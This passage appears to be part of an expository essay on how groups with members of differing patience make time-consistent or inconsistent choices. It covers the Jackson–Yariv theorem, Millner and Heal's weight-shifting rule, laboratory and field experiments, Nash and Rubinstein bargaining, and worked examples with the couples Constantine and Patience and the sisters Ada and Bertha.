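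Jackson and Yariv fitted the choices with the formula

a × (sum of payoffs) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of payoffs)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A subject with a = 1 is a pure utilitarian, and a lower a means a stronger dislike of inequality. If everyone has to share the same a, the best value is 0.75, which correctly predicts about 72% of the choices. Giving each subject her own a raises this only to 82%. Just under a third of the subjects acted as pure utilitarians. Most of the others gave inequality a small weight, although somewhere between 15% and 25% cared about little else. Present bias was typical of subjects with a slight dislike of inequality, while those with the strongest dislike tended to switch in both directions.

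Dislike of inequality can cause reversals that adding up utilities would not. Suppose the later reward in the table had been 200 tokens instead of 160. A pure utilitarian would then wait in both choices. A subject with a = 0.75 would refuse to wait in the immediate choice, because waiting would replace payoffs of 105 and 105 with 40 and 180 and raise the total by only 10. She would wait in the delayed choice, because the early payoffs are already unequal, at 21 and 95, and waiting adds 54 to the total. The 75% figure therefore probably includes some people whose present bias came partly from a concern for fairness, and it overstates how many were only adding up utilities.

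Jackson and Yariv used groups of three so that they could also look for voting cycles. They say that cycles were common, especially in additional sessions where subjects voted on the plans, and that these matched the theory closely, but they give no figures.

### Whether the planners would have changed their minds

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that none of these experiments tests time consistency, because the subjects made one-off choices. A subject who takes 105 blue tokens over 160 red ones, and 160 grey over 105 red, violates stationarity. To find out whether she would also abandon a plan, the experimenters would have had to let her choose one, pay the group its first-period consumption, and then ask her to choose again from what remained.

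The objection is correct, and it matters in practice because Halevy's students in Vancouver often had one property without the other. A planner who prefers the 160 grey tokens to the 105 red ones might keep to that choice when the next period came, either because she felt bound by her plan or because she now gave the patient member more weight. No time passes in the token experiment, so her choices don't show whether she would keep the plan or drop it.

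The design isolates how people combine the interests of members whose patience they know. Most people made the kind of compromise that leads to present bias, although they were not instructed to add up payoffs and every member they chose for was consistent.

### Groups that decide again weeks later

To test whether groups keep to their plans, Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon brought 60 people into a laboratory at the University of Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart (*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, 2013). Their questions resembled Halevy's. Each person named the amount she would find just as good as €100 received four or eight weeks later. Some questions were about dates close at hand, and others were about dates that a later session would reach. Groups of five answered the same questions about €500, which they would share equally.

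Group members first entered their answers in four straw polls and saw one another's answers, identified only by colour. They then voted, and the median of the five votes became the group's answer.

The groups were much more patient than their members. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues counted an answer as patient if the person or group would not accept any less money to get it sooner. 42% of individual answers and 81% of group answers were patient. Ten of the twelve groups gave mostly patient answers, compared with 30% of the individuals.

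The median rule alone would not have produced this, because most of the private answers were impatient. More than half of the final votes differed from the voter's private answer. In 54% of cases the group's decision was more patient than the member's own, and in 8% it was less patient. Of the people who were patient on their own, 78% got what they wanted in most of the group decisions, while none of the impatient people did. The patient members had no more votes than anyone else, so they must have persuaded the others or given them an answer to settle on. The version that Denant-Boèmont and colleagues published in 2016 adds evidence that the effect comes from being in a group, not from answering repeatedly or choosing on behalf of other people.

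They also found that the groups were highly time consistent and the individuals were not, but this part of the result is weaker. A group that insists on the full €500 every time has no impatience that could vary from one date to another, so its consistency follows from its patience. With only twelve groups, small reversals would also be hard to detect. The individuals, moreover, were not very inconsistent. On average, their answers changed by only 2% to 3% between the plan and the day, and the only statistically significant change was toward more patience than planned.

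Denant-Boèmont and colleagues also added up the members' private answers to calculate what a hypothetical planner would have chosen. The planner's choices were inconsistent, which they see as a replication of Jackson and Yariv's finding. But the planner's reversals closely follow those of the individuals, so they may have come from the members' own inconsistency rather than from combining their answers.

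The payments in Rennes were in money, which people can save or borrow against. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, instead asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits, a normal part of their job, between two dates one week apart. Each worker did this alone and also with a randomly chosen partner. They decided a week before the earlier date and again when it arrived. Both times, they answered for fifteen exchange rates, such as one where doing a visit on the earlier date removed 0.8 of a visit from the later one. Each worker had to carry out one of her decisions, selected at random, so a careless answer could leave her with a schedule she didn't want.

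This is a full test of time consistency because the same people faced the same choice twice. When the earlier day came, workers deciding alone assigned about 9% fewer visits to it than they had a week before, and pairs assigned about 13% fewer. Pairing therefore made the reversals larger, but these workers were already present-biased on their own, unlike the members in the token experiment. Chaudhry and Hussain also estimated a present bias for each worker and each pair. A pair's bias mostly followed that of its more present-biased member, and differences in the partners' discount rates and bargaining power helped explain it.

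The two experiments thus had opposite results. In Rennes the groups followed their patient members, while in Pakistan the pairs followed the partner more inclined to put things off. The reason is unclear. Perhaps it is easier to persuade someone to wait for money than to do a tiring job today. The procedure may matter too, since the pairs of health workers had no middle member and no straw polls.

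Other work suggests that groups can be more patient without being more consistent. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues cite two studies in which couples were more patient when they decided together than separately, but still violated stationarity. They also cite an experiment in which groups that had to decide unanimously were more patient than groups that decided by majority vote.

### What couples buy

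Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume Now or Later?*, studied what couples bought outside the laboratory. They used a Spanish survey to follow 2,083 married couples through four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. They asked whether a couple's purchases across eight kinds of spending, such as food, clothing, petrol and restaurant meals, could have come from one consistent decision maker.

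Their test does not assume any particular utility function. It looks for a discount factor β and a utility number for each quarter's basket of goods, such that for any two quarters s and t

uₛ − uₜ ≤ (cost of basket s − cost of basket t) / βᵗ⁻¹

with both baskets priced as in quarter t, after discounting for interest. The idea is that if basket s would have given the couple much more utility in quarter t for little extra money, they should have bought it then. If no numbers satisfy every such inequality, the couple cannot have been maximising one unchanging utility function with that discount factor. Adams and colleagues tried discount factors between 0.9 and 1 per quarter.

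Only 14% of the couples passed. Imaginary couples who spent the same budgets at random would have passed about 15% of the time, so treating a couple as a single consistent person didn't help explain their shopping. Allowing for errors in the recorded prices and quantities barely helped. The 189 people in the survey who lived alone passed about 14 percentage points more often than random shoppers would have, which suggests that some of the couples' inconsistency came from there being two people in each couple.

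Adams and colleagues then gave each spouse a separate discount factor and assumed that the couple had made a plan for the whole year, with fixed weights on the two spouses. Now 97% of couples passed, compared with about 41% of random shoppers. About three-quarters of the couples who passed needed a gap of no more than 0.02 between the spouses' quarterly discount factors.

The couples might instead have been equally patient but renegotiated how much weight each spouse had in their decisions. When the weights could change every quarter, 98% of couples passed the test, but so did nearly 99% of random shoppers, so this explanation fitted almost any behaviour. Different discount factors are the better explanation, though the test is still fairly easy to pass, because the survey does not record which spouse consumed what and the goods can be divided in whatever way lets a couple pass. For the same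 reason, the data cannot show whether the husband or the wife was more patient.

Adams and colleagues conclude that differences in patience make couples time inconsistent. Millner and Heal draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They argue that the first test is too strict, because it uses the same combined definition of consistency as Jackson and Yariv's theorem. Any couple that gives weight to both members will fail it if the two differ in patience, even if the couple never departs from a plan. The model that fits 97% of the couples describes people who settle on a plan at the start and carry it out. On this reading, most of the Spanish couples behaved as if they were time consistent.

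Millner and Heal are right about the definition, but the data do not establish that couples keep their plans. Adams and colleagues did not test a couple with different discount factors who replan every quarter with the same weights, and such a couple's purchases might also have passed. A year is also a short time over which to observe a marriage. In 2007, the economist Maurizio Mazzocco had rejected the fixed-plan model using other data. Adams and colleagues suspect that his result came from his statistical assumptions or from how he constructed his data, which did not follow the same households over time, rather than from couples breaking their commitments.

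## Two heirs and a shared stock

Millner and Heal's reading of the Spanish data follows from a broader objection to the Jackson–Yariv theorem. They explain this objection with a story about an inheritance. Ada and Bertha, identical twins who are single and childless, inherit a fortune from a cousin who left no will. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner who wants to treat them equally gives each of them half, lets them spend it as they please and leaves, not expecting to return.

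Ten years later, someone asks the planner to check on the sisters again. Ada has lived well and has little left, while Bertha has been careful. The planner reasons that nobody can change the past and that the sisters are in the same position as before, only ten years older. She gives Ada enough of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again, and Ada promptly spends hers.

This planner is time invariant but not time consistent, because her original plan was to let Bertha keep what she saved. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. Anyone who does rejects time invariance, at least in this case.

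### The time-invariance objection

Jackson and Yariv's collective utility function does not depend on the date, so a composite agent that uses it must judge the future the same way at sixty and at seventy. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of consistency is close to the usual one when the agent evaluates streams the same way in each period. Millner and Heal complain that the footnote does not make clear how much of the theorem depends on this condition.

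The theorem shows that a compromise between members who differ in patience cannot be stationary, so it must also lack time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv conclude that it must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal reply that it can be time-consistent if it is not time-invariant.

Jackson and Yariv use Koopmans's axioms. In 1964, Koopmans and two co-authors warned that stationarity concerns only the ranking that guides today's decisions and implies nothing about the ranking that will apply a period later.

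The theorem remains correct despite the objection. Constantine and Patience still break their plans if they decide afresh each day with equal weights. But the theorem no longer shows that every fair compromise between them must be inconsistent, and the question becomes whether they ought to keep their weights equal. We cannot answer this by observing how the members choose on their own. Ada and Bertha each have a constant discount factor, so each is both time consistent and time invariant. Millner and Heal conclude that choosing between the two properties for the pair is an ethical matter.

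### How the weights must shift

Suppose a composite starts with weight wᵢ on member i and chooses the plan that maximises the weighted sum of the members' discounted utilities. When date τ arrives, nothing can alter the utility from earlier periods. The part of the sum that the composite can still affect is, for each member,

wᵢδᵢ^τ × [u(c_τ) + δᵢu(c_τ₊₁) + δᵢ²u(c_τ₊₂) + …]

The expression in square brackets is the member's own discounted utility, as she would calculate it at date τ. To judge the rest of the plan as it did at the start, the composite must therefore multiply that utility by wᵢδᵢ^τ. If it rescales the weights to add up to 1, member i's weight at date τ is

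wᵢ(τ) = wᵢδᵢ^τ / (w₁δ₁^τ + w₂δ₂^τ + … + wₙδₙ^τ)

Millner and Heal prove that a weighted utilitarian composite which counts more than one member, with different discount factors, is time consistent exactly when tomorrow's weights are proportional to wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is member i's weight today and δᵢ is that member's discount factor. If two streams start with the same consumption today, today's composite ranks them by what comes next, with weight wᵢδᵢ on each member's utility from tomorrow on. Tomorrow's composite ranks the same two continuations with its own weights. The rankings agree for every such pair of streams only if the two sets of weights are proportional.

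In a 2023 correction to Millner and Heal, Wei Ma found that the "only if" part can fail when some members have the same discount factor. For example, if two members also have the same utility function and consume together, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the group's preferences. The original claim holds if all the discount factors differ, as they do for two sisters who are not equally patient.

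In this example, Ada has the same discount factor as Constantine (0.5), Bertha has the same one as Patience (0.8), and they start with equal weights. Pakhnin shows that, with two members, each member's weight in the next period is their current weight multiplied by their discount factor, then rescaled so the weights sum to 1. After one period the products are 0.25 and 0.4, so Ada's weight is 38% and Bertha's is 62%. Bertha's weight is 91% after five periods and 99% after ten, and it tends to 100%.

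These are also Patience's shares of the value of distant treats. The couple's first plan already favoured her more for later days, and a composite that keeps its plans gives her that much influence when those days come. On the day of the smaller treat, the couple would now value 15 units a day later at 15 × 0.685, or about 10.3, so they would pass up the 10 as planned.

Ada's weight never reaches zero, so the composite never becomes exactly like Bertha, but after ten periods the two are hard to tell apart. A composite with three or more members likewise ends up behaving like the most patient member that started with any weight, however small.

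Millner and Heal's rule restores consistency, and it also arises when members share a stock efficiently. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, models a group that pools its capital, consumes some of the output and reinvests the rest. He lets the members' weights vary freely over time and looks for divisions that cannot be changed to make one member better off without making another worse off. In these efficient plans, the weights follow the rule, and the group's discount factor in each period is the average of its members' discount factors under the current weights. For Ada and Bertha, this average rises from 0.65 towards 0.8.

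### Whether the impatient member has had her share

A composite that gives Ada 1% of the weight at seventy appears to treat her badly. The usual defence is that she had her share first. If the weights apply to the sisters' whole lives from the date of the inheritance, they need not have changed at all. Ada's good years still count towards her total, and the rest of her life adds little to it because, at sixty, she cared little about being seventy. Millner and Heal suggest two reasons for counting the past. People may still benefit from having enjoyed themselves, even though their choices cannot show it, and the date of the inheritance may be a morally natural place to start counting.

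The defence works only if Ada has actually had her turn. Her weight falls over time by the same amount whether she has spent the decade buying cars or has had nothing. In the earlier example of a prize that grows by half each day, Constantine and Patience could use these weights and wait until the third day. By then, Constantine's weight would have fallen from 50% to about 20%, although he would have consumed nothing. The rule makes the couple consistent, but it can't be defended on the grounds that Constantine has already had his turn.

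It is also not obvious how far to hold people to their past choices. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) considers Al, who was born rich and squandered his wealth, and Bill, who was born poor and saved. A planner who always helps whoever will be worse off from now on would take from Bill to help Al. Miyagishima proves that no such planner can also be time consistent and respect unanimity, even if the two men are equally patient.

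For example, suppose both men have a discount factor of 0.5 and linear utility. Al consumes 20 units in the first period and nothing afterwards, while Bill consumes nothing in the first period and 10 units in every later one. After the first period, the planner wants to move 2 units per period from Bill to Al. If she is consistent, she must also have wanted this transfer at the start.

At the start, however, Al's stream is as good for him as 10 units in every period, and Bill's is as good for him as 5. The transfer raises Al's equivalent to 11 and lowers Bill's to 4, so from that initial standpoint the planner is taking from the poorer man to help the richer one.

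Miyagishima's alternative is to compare whole lives, including the past, and favour whoever has the worse one. This is consistent, and it would let Bertha keep her savings as long as Ada's life has gone at least as well as hers. But the planner may have to leave Al in poverty, which, as Miyagishima notes, some philosophers consider too harsh.

Pakhnin raises a different worry about efficient plans in which each member consumes separately. Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that under such plans, everyone's consumption except the most patient member's eventually falls towards zero. A smaller difference in patience only makes this take longer. With discount factors of 0.79 and 0.8, the less patient member's weight halves relative to the other's about every 55 periods. Pakhnin thinks this makes efficiency a doubtful ideal for people who differ in patience.

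The case for shifting weights is weakest when the later members are different people from the original ones. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens are "avaricious" and care little about their descendants, while others are "benevolent" and care a lot. If the country kept to its first plan, avaricious citizens would have almost no say after a few generations, because of consumption that only their ancestors enjoyed.

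In an earlier working paper, Millner and Heal thought most people would find time invariance the more attractive principle in this case. In the published article, they say only that it more plausibly describes how successive generations decide, and make no claim about whether it is right.

### A stock of 100 units

The figures in the rest of this section are the author's own calculations unless otherwise attributed. They use a simplified version of a model that Millner and Heal solve in continuous time. Ada and Bertha share a stock of 100 units and have equal weights. In each period they consume part of it together, and what they leave grows by 30% (R = 1.3). Each sister gets utility ln(c) from consuming c.

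With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the initial stock among the periods in proportion to the weight on each period's utility. Ada's weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, so on her own she would spend half of the stock in the first period. Bertha's add up to 5, so she would spend a fifth. The pair's weights are the averages of Ada's and Bertha's and add up to 3.5, so together they spend 1/3.5 of the stock, or 28.6%, in the first period. The return does not affect this share, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means that they need to save less, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

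If the sisters replan with equal weights every period, only the size of the stock changes, so they spend 28.6% of it each time. The stock shrinks by about 7% per period, and about 48 units are left after ten periods.

Foresight doesn't help them. Leaving 1% more in the stock raises consumption by 1% in every later period, whatever share they go on to spend, so the best choice today is the same whether or not they expect to keep their plan. With the growing prize, by contrast, a couple who foresaw that they wouldn't keep their plan would take the prize on the first day.

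If the sisters commit to their first plan, they also start by spending 28.6%, but the share then falls. It is 26.0% after one period, 21.1% after five and 20.1% after ten, close to the 20% that Bertha would choose. The stock dips to about 88 and then grows.

| How the stock is run | Share spent at the start | Share spent after ten periods | Stock left after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada decides alone | 50% | 50% | 1 |
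| The sisters replan with equal weights | 28.6% | 28.6% | 48 |
| The sisters keep to the best fixed share | 24.1% | 24.1% | 87 |
| The sisters commit to their first plan | 28.6% | 20.1% | 106 |
| Bertha decides alone | 20% | 20% | 148 |

The middle row corresponds to Millner and Heal's "second best" planner. They show that a planner who replans with fixed weights always spends too fast by her own standards, and would do better in every period if she could hand the decision to someone who gave more weight to the patient members. For the sisters, this means spending 24.1% of the stock in every period. Keeping to this rule takes some discipline, because in each period the pair would do better still by spending 28.6% once and then returning to the rule.

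The table also shows that when the patient sister, Bertha, has no more weight than the impatient one, she eventually controls the saving rate if the sisters commit to a plan, but never does if they keep replanning.

### Who wants to commit

Committing raises the equally weighted sum of the sisters' utilities, but only Bertha benefits. Compared with replanning, the committed plan gives them less to consume from the second period to the sixth and more from the seventh onwards. Bertha gains as much as if she consumed about 7% more in every period, while Ada loses as much as if she consumed about 5% less. The fixed share of 24.1% would be even worse for Ada, because it cuts consumption from the first period.

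The sisters can therefore disagree about whether to bind themselves. If doing so requires Ada's consent, equal weights alone give her no reason to consent.

Bertha could offer Ada a better plan. If the committed plan starts with a weight of 65% on Ada, the sisters spend 32.8% of the stock in the first period and have a little over 85 units left after ten periods. Compared with replanning, each sister gains the equivalent of slightly more than 2% of her consumption in every period. Replanning wastes enough that both sisters can gain from ending it, provided that Ada gets more at the beginning.

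Whether a plan survives once it is under way depends on who can reopen it. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, found that an efficient plan without commitment is not time consistent but is renegotiation-proof, meaning it is stable against proposals to change it. After one period, for example, the plan calls for spending 26.0% of the stock, while Ada would like the pair to spend half and Bertha a fifth. Going back to 28.6% would please Ada but hurt Bertha, and any other revision that helped one of them would also hurt the other.

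The sisters will keep to the plan without outside enforcement if changing it requires both signatures, but not if an equal-weights planner can reopen it alone. A composite's ability to keep its plans thus depends partly on whether the initial approval must be renewed each period or stands until everyone agrees to withdraw it.

### Separate accounts

If the sisters consume separately, they can avoid the problem by dividing the stock at the start. Ada gets 2/7 of it, or 28.6 units, and Bertha gets 5/7, or 71.4. In the first period, Ada spends half of her share and Bertha a fifth of hers, or 14.3 units each. Their total of 28.6 equals first-period spending under the committed plan.

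In the second period, Ada has 18.6 units and spends 9.3, while Bertha has 74.3 and spends 14.9. Together they spend 26.0% of what they have, again as in the committed plan. After ten periods, Ada has 0.4 units and Bertha has 105.7. The share they spend together falls because Bertha owns a growing part of the stock, although neither sister changes her own rate.

Millner and Heal prove that, for logarithmic utility, every plan a time-consistent planner might choose matches some initial division of the stock, and every division matches such a plan. Neither sister has to commit to a plan in advance, because someone with a constant discount factor sticks to her plans anyway.

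Separate accounts work only if no one redistributes them later. Millner and Heal point out that a planner who can seize and redistribute property in each period is in the same position as one who replans. The returning planner does this. If she had given each sister 50 units, Ada would have less than 1 left after ten periods and Bertha would have 74. The planner would then take about 37 from Bertha. Separate accounts therefore require a promise about ownership instead of a promise about spending, and the promise about ownership may be easier to keep.

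Ada might still prefer the shared stock. A planner who replans with equal weights gives each sister half of whatever the pair consume, so Ada continues to live partly off savings that Bertha would have kept for herself. Replacing this arrangement with an account of 28.6 units would be as bad for Ada as losing 30% of her consumption in every period.

But any division that puts between 41 and 54 units in Ada's account and the rest in Bertha's leaves both sisters better off than replanning. The planner's original equal split falls within this range.

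Millner and Heal also prove that if the planner divides the stock as her weights imply, as with 2/7 and 5/7 here, she will prefer the result to replanning whenever she looks back. Their proof relies on continuous time, but the sisters' case moves in steps. In their case, an equal-weights planner would still prefer the separate accounts after ten periods but not after eleven, because by then Ada has so little left.

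The sisters cannot divide a good they can only use together, such as clean air. For such goods, Millner and Heal suggest that larger groups vote on consumption one period at a time, which gives control to the median member. A majority always prefers voting this way to having a planner who replans with fixed weights.

### What counts as equal weights

Ada could object that 28.6 units against 71.4 is a strange result for a rule that weighs the sisters equally. It happens because one unit of utility per period adds up to 2 for Ada and 5 for Bertha. Bertha's interests therefore count for more only because she cares about more of the future.

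The sisters can correct for this by multiplying each total by 1 − δ, so that a constant stream counts as 1 for both. Weighting the rescaled totals equally is the same as giving Ada's original total a weight of 5/7 and Bertha's a weight of 2/7.

| | Equal weights on the original totals | Equal weights on the rescaled totals |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's separate account | 28.6 | 50 |
| Bertha's separate account | 71.4 | 50 |
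| Share spent in the first period | 28.6% | 35% |
| Stock left after ten periods of replanning | 48 | 19 |
| Stock left after ten periods of commitment | 106 | 75 |

The sisters' preferences are the same in both columns, because multiplying a member's utility by a positive number does not change any choice she would make. Watching Ada and Bertha choose therefore cannot show which column is the equal one.

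Millner and Heal give a reason to prefer the rescaled version. It is the only one that leads to equal accounts, and so the only one under which neither sister would prefer the other's account. But it does not protect Ada's influence for long. If the sisters commit, Bertha's weight still rises from 2/7 (about 29%) to about 98% after ten periods.

Sprumont (2025), in *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem*, derives a similar scale from general principles. One principle is that the members' discount factors should not affect how the group ranks constant streams. Together with time consistency, unanimity, and even-handedness between members and between outcomes, this implies that the group must rescale each member's utility to a common range, such as 0 for her worst possible stream and 1 for her best, before comparing lifetimes. If the group also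 ignores its members' past consumption, it must rank streams by the sum of these rescaled utilities.

The choice of scale can matter a lot for public policy. Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked experts on public projects what discount rate governments should apply to people's well-being, and Millner and Heal treated the 180 answers as the members of an imaginary group. With rescaled weights, a planner who replans behaves like one person with a discount rate of 1.15% a year, the average of the experts' recommendations. The median expert recommended 0.53%. With equal weights on the original totals, Millner and Heal's formula gives a rate of about 0.00001%, because many experts recommended rates close to zero and their totals are large enough to outweigh everyone else's.

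## Members who bargain over saving

A composite agent that multiplies its members' utilities, instead of adding them, doesn't have to choose a scale for them. Doubling all of Constantine's utility numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The mathematician John Nash proposed such a rule in 1950 for two people who must reach an agreement. If an agreement is worth u₁ and u₂ to them, and failing to agree is worth d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

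(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

In the weighted version, each member's gain has an exponent, and the exponents add up to 1. A member with a larger exponent has more influence.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agency, applies the same rule to the subagents within one mind and calls the result geometric rationality. His composite maximises a weighted geometric mean of its subagents' expected utilities. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that this is equivalent to Nash bargaining in which every subagent gets zero utility if they fail to agree, and that a lottery can score higher than any sure option. For example, if one subagent gets 1 unit of utility only from going out and the other gets 1 only from staying in, either choice gives a product of zero, while a coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and so a product of 0.25.

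### Single treats at different dates

The calculations for Constantine and Patience in this section, and later for Ada and Bertha, are the author's own. Suppose the couple get no treat if they fail to agree. The treat of 10 today is worth 10 to each of them, for a product of 100. The treat of 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5 to him and 12 to her, for a product of 90, so they take the 10.

If both treats come a day later, the products are 5 × 8 = 40 and 3.75 × 9.6 = 36. The couple still choose the smaller treat, and they take it when the day comes. Each further day of delay multiplies both products by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the ranking never changes. The couple behave like one person whose discount factor is the geometric mean of theirs, √0.4, or about 0.632. That person needs a return of 1.58 to wait, at any distance.

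Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, prove that the weighted geometric mean is the only rule for ranking single dated rewards that meets three conditions:

- The group follows any preference that its members share.
- It compares two dates using only the members' own comparisons of those dates.
- If it consults its members again later and applies the same rule to their answers, it gets the ranking it had at the start.

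The ordinary average, which the couple used when they added up their utilities, fails the third condition.

The theorem covers members with any form of discounting and does not specify their weights. For this couple, different weights can produce any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.8. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, point out that any discount factor in that range respects unanimity when the choice is between single rewards at known dates. The couple can therefore avoid reversals fairly easily, even by just agreeing on 0.65.

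### Treats with uncertain dates

Mu and colleagues also consider rewards that arrive at a random time, like a parcel that might come tomorrow or next week. They look for group preferences that respect unanimity and don't change when every option is put off by the same delay, even a random one. Such a group must find the certain delay that each member considers as good as the uncertain one, then take a weighted average of these delays. This formula can be rewritten as a weighted Nash product of the members' expected discounted utilities, so the product meets a stricter requirement here than it does when dates are known.

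The drawback is that the group violates independence, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in cases where the choice makes no difference. Suppose Constantine and Patience can have a treat tomorrow for certain, or toss a coin to get it either today or in four days. Per unit of treat, the certain option is worth 0.5 to Constantine and 0.8 to Patience, and the coin toss is worth 0.53 and 0.70. They choose tomorrow because the product of their values is higher for the certain option (0.40) than for the coin toss (0.37).

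Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a hold-up will delay the treat for five days whatever they choose. The product is then 0.0293 for the certain option and 0.0297 for the coin, so they plan to toss the coin. A five-day wait is much worse for Constantine than for Patience, and choosing the higher product compensates him when there is no hold-up. But if they learn that there is no hold-up and bargain again, they choose tomorrow. The couple can therefore still change their minds when they get news, though no longer merely because time has passed.

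Garrabrant accepts this consequence. He rejects independence and answers these reversals with a form of commitment, in which the couple would keep to the policy they agreed on before the news arrived.

### Streams of consumption

The rule's advantage disappears when the couple choose among whole streams of utility. Suppose they each expect 100 units of utility every day forever. This stream is worth 200 to Constantine and 500 to Patience. They can also each invest one unit and get back 1.65 the next day.

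| Plan | Worth to Constantine | Worth to Patience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 200 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Invest 1 today | 199.825 | 500.320 | 99,976 |
| Invest 1 tomorrow | 199.9125 | 500.256 | 100,007 |

The members refuse to invest today but plan to invest tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, they face the choice in the first two rows again, and if they bargain afresh, they refuse again.

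The reason is that for small changes a product behaves like a weighted sum. If a plan changes Constantine's total by a and Patience's by b, the product rises when

a/200 + b/500 > 0

so each unit of his utility counts two and a half times as much as each unit of hers. As shares, the weights are 5/7 and 2/7. These are the weights that Ada and Bertha got by rescaling their totals so that a constant stream counted equally for both. The Nash product does this rescaling by itself, at least when consumption is steady.

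The couple's discount factor between today and tomorrow is then

(5/7 × 0.5) + (2/7 × 0.8) = 0.586

and between tomorrow and the day after it is

(5/7 × 0.5² + 2/7 × 0.8²) / 0.586 = 0.617

At a return of 1.65, a unit invested today is worth 0.586 × 1.65, or about 0.97, which is less than the unit given up. A unit invested tomorrow is worth 0.617 × 1.65, or about 1.02. The couple need a return of 1.71 to invest today and 1.62 to invest tomorrow, and the required return falls towards 1.25 for distant days. When they added up their utilities with equal weights, they needed only 1.54 to invest today, so bargaining makes them less patient and widens the range of returns at which they can reverse a decision.

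The Jackson–Yariv theorem predicts this, since the product is smooth, respects unanimity and doesn't reproduce either partner's preferences. Chambers and colleagues likewise warn that their result applies to dated rewards, and that respecting unanimity over streams would bring back additive aggregation.

Oddly, the product over streams, unlike the weighted sum, also lets a gain that the couple will receive whatever they do change their choice. Suppose they learn that they will each receive an extra 1,000 units of utility in five days, whether or not they invest. The news raises Constantine's total to about 231 and Patience's to about 828. Because she has gained more, the product now gives her less weight, and the return they need today rises from 1.71 to 1.77. They now refuse an investment returning 1.74, which they would have accepted before the news.

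Much depends on what happens if the couple fail to agree. If they would carry on consuming 100 a day, Constantine loses by any investment that returns less than 2, so no agreement at 1.65 benefits them both. He refuses to invest today and refuses in advance for every later day. The couple never reverse themselves, but only because each has a veto, as in Wentworth's committee.

### Trading early consumption for late

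Constantine and Patience can both do better if they stop splitting each day's utility equally. Suppose they receive one unit of utility a day and can divide it however they like. Splitting it equally every day is worth 1 to him and 2.5 to her. If he takes the whole unit on the first two days and she takes it every day after that, he gets 1.5 and she gets 3.2. This division has the largest Nash product.

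Game theorists study such exchanges in repeated games, where the same players meet again and again. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that equally patient players can get only averages of the single-round payoffs from a long series of rounds. Players who differ in patience can both gain by trading payoffs across time. Fujishige and Chen (2013) find that, in general, players can achieve more in this way as the number of rounds grows.

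A market would lead Constantine and Patience to the same division. If they buy days with equal budgets, the prices at which every day sells are proportional to 0.67, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.16 for the first four days, and each later price is 0.8 times the one before. The market's discount factor is therefore 0.5 between the first two days, both of which Constantine buys, then 0.6, and 0.8 from then on. Chambers and colleagues prove that in this market, members with constant discount factors always produce prices that imply more patience over longer delays. So even a couple who trade efficiently look present-biased to someone who observes only the prices.

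The plan is weak because Constantine has nothing to look forward to once his two days are over, so he would then lose nothing by carrying out a threat to end it. If the couple bargained afresh each day as if the new plan would last, he would get the first two days of every new plan, and Patience would never receive anything. Lehrer and Pauzner prove more generally that many trades cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though both players would, judged from the start, be better off than they could be on their own.

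Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people find such trades. They recruited 204 participants at Princeton to play a game in which two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gave the first player 6 points and the second player 1, and the other reversed these payoffs. If the players failed to coordinate, both got nothing. After each round, a player stayed in the game with a fixed probability, which served as her discount factor. The players could talk before each game.

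When both players had a discount factor of 0.9, they took turns in 91% of games. When one had 0.3 and the other 0.9, they almost never took turns. In 93% of games, the impatient player got the 6 points first, usually for two or three rounds, and the patient player got them in every later round.

| Plan | Impatient player's expected points | Patient player's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, impatient player first | 6.9 | 33.7 |
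| Impatient player first for two rounds | 7.9 | 50.5 |
| Impatient player first for three rounds | 8.4 | 46.5 |

Two rounds is the efficient number by Agranov and colleagues' standard and also gives the largest Nash product. Most pairs chose three. Compared with two rounds, this gave the patient player about four points less and the impatient player less than half a point more.

The experiment is good evidence that people notice the chance to trade, but it did not really test whether they keep their word. Once the patient player insisted on her preferred outcome, the impatient one got 1 point by going along and nothing by refusing. Constantine, by contrast, would gain by taking Patience's unit on the third day.

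### Patience as a source of bargaining power

The Nash solution takes the members' weights as given. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, derives the outcome from a bargaining process in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each refusal adds a period of delay.

Suppose Constantine makes the first offer. He needs to give Patience only as much as she would get by refusing and making her own offer a day later. Let x be his share when he proposes and y be hers when she does. Then

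1 − x = 0.8y and 1 − y = 0.5x

which gives x = 1/3 and y = 5/6. He therefore gets a third of the pie if he goes first and a sixth if she does. Patience does better because waiting costs her less, and he knows it, so he offers her a good deal at once. The couple never actually wait.

Going first matters less when refusals cause shorter delays. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that as these delays shrink toward zero, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution. If the players differ in patience, the solution is weighted, and each player's weight is inversely proportional to their discount rate. Constantine's weight would be about 24% and Patience's about 76%.

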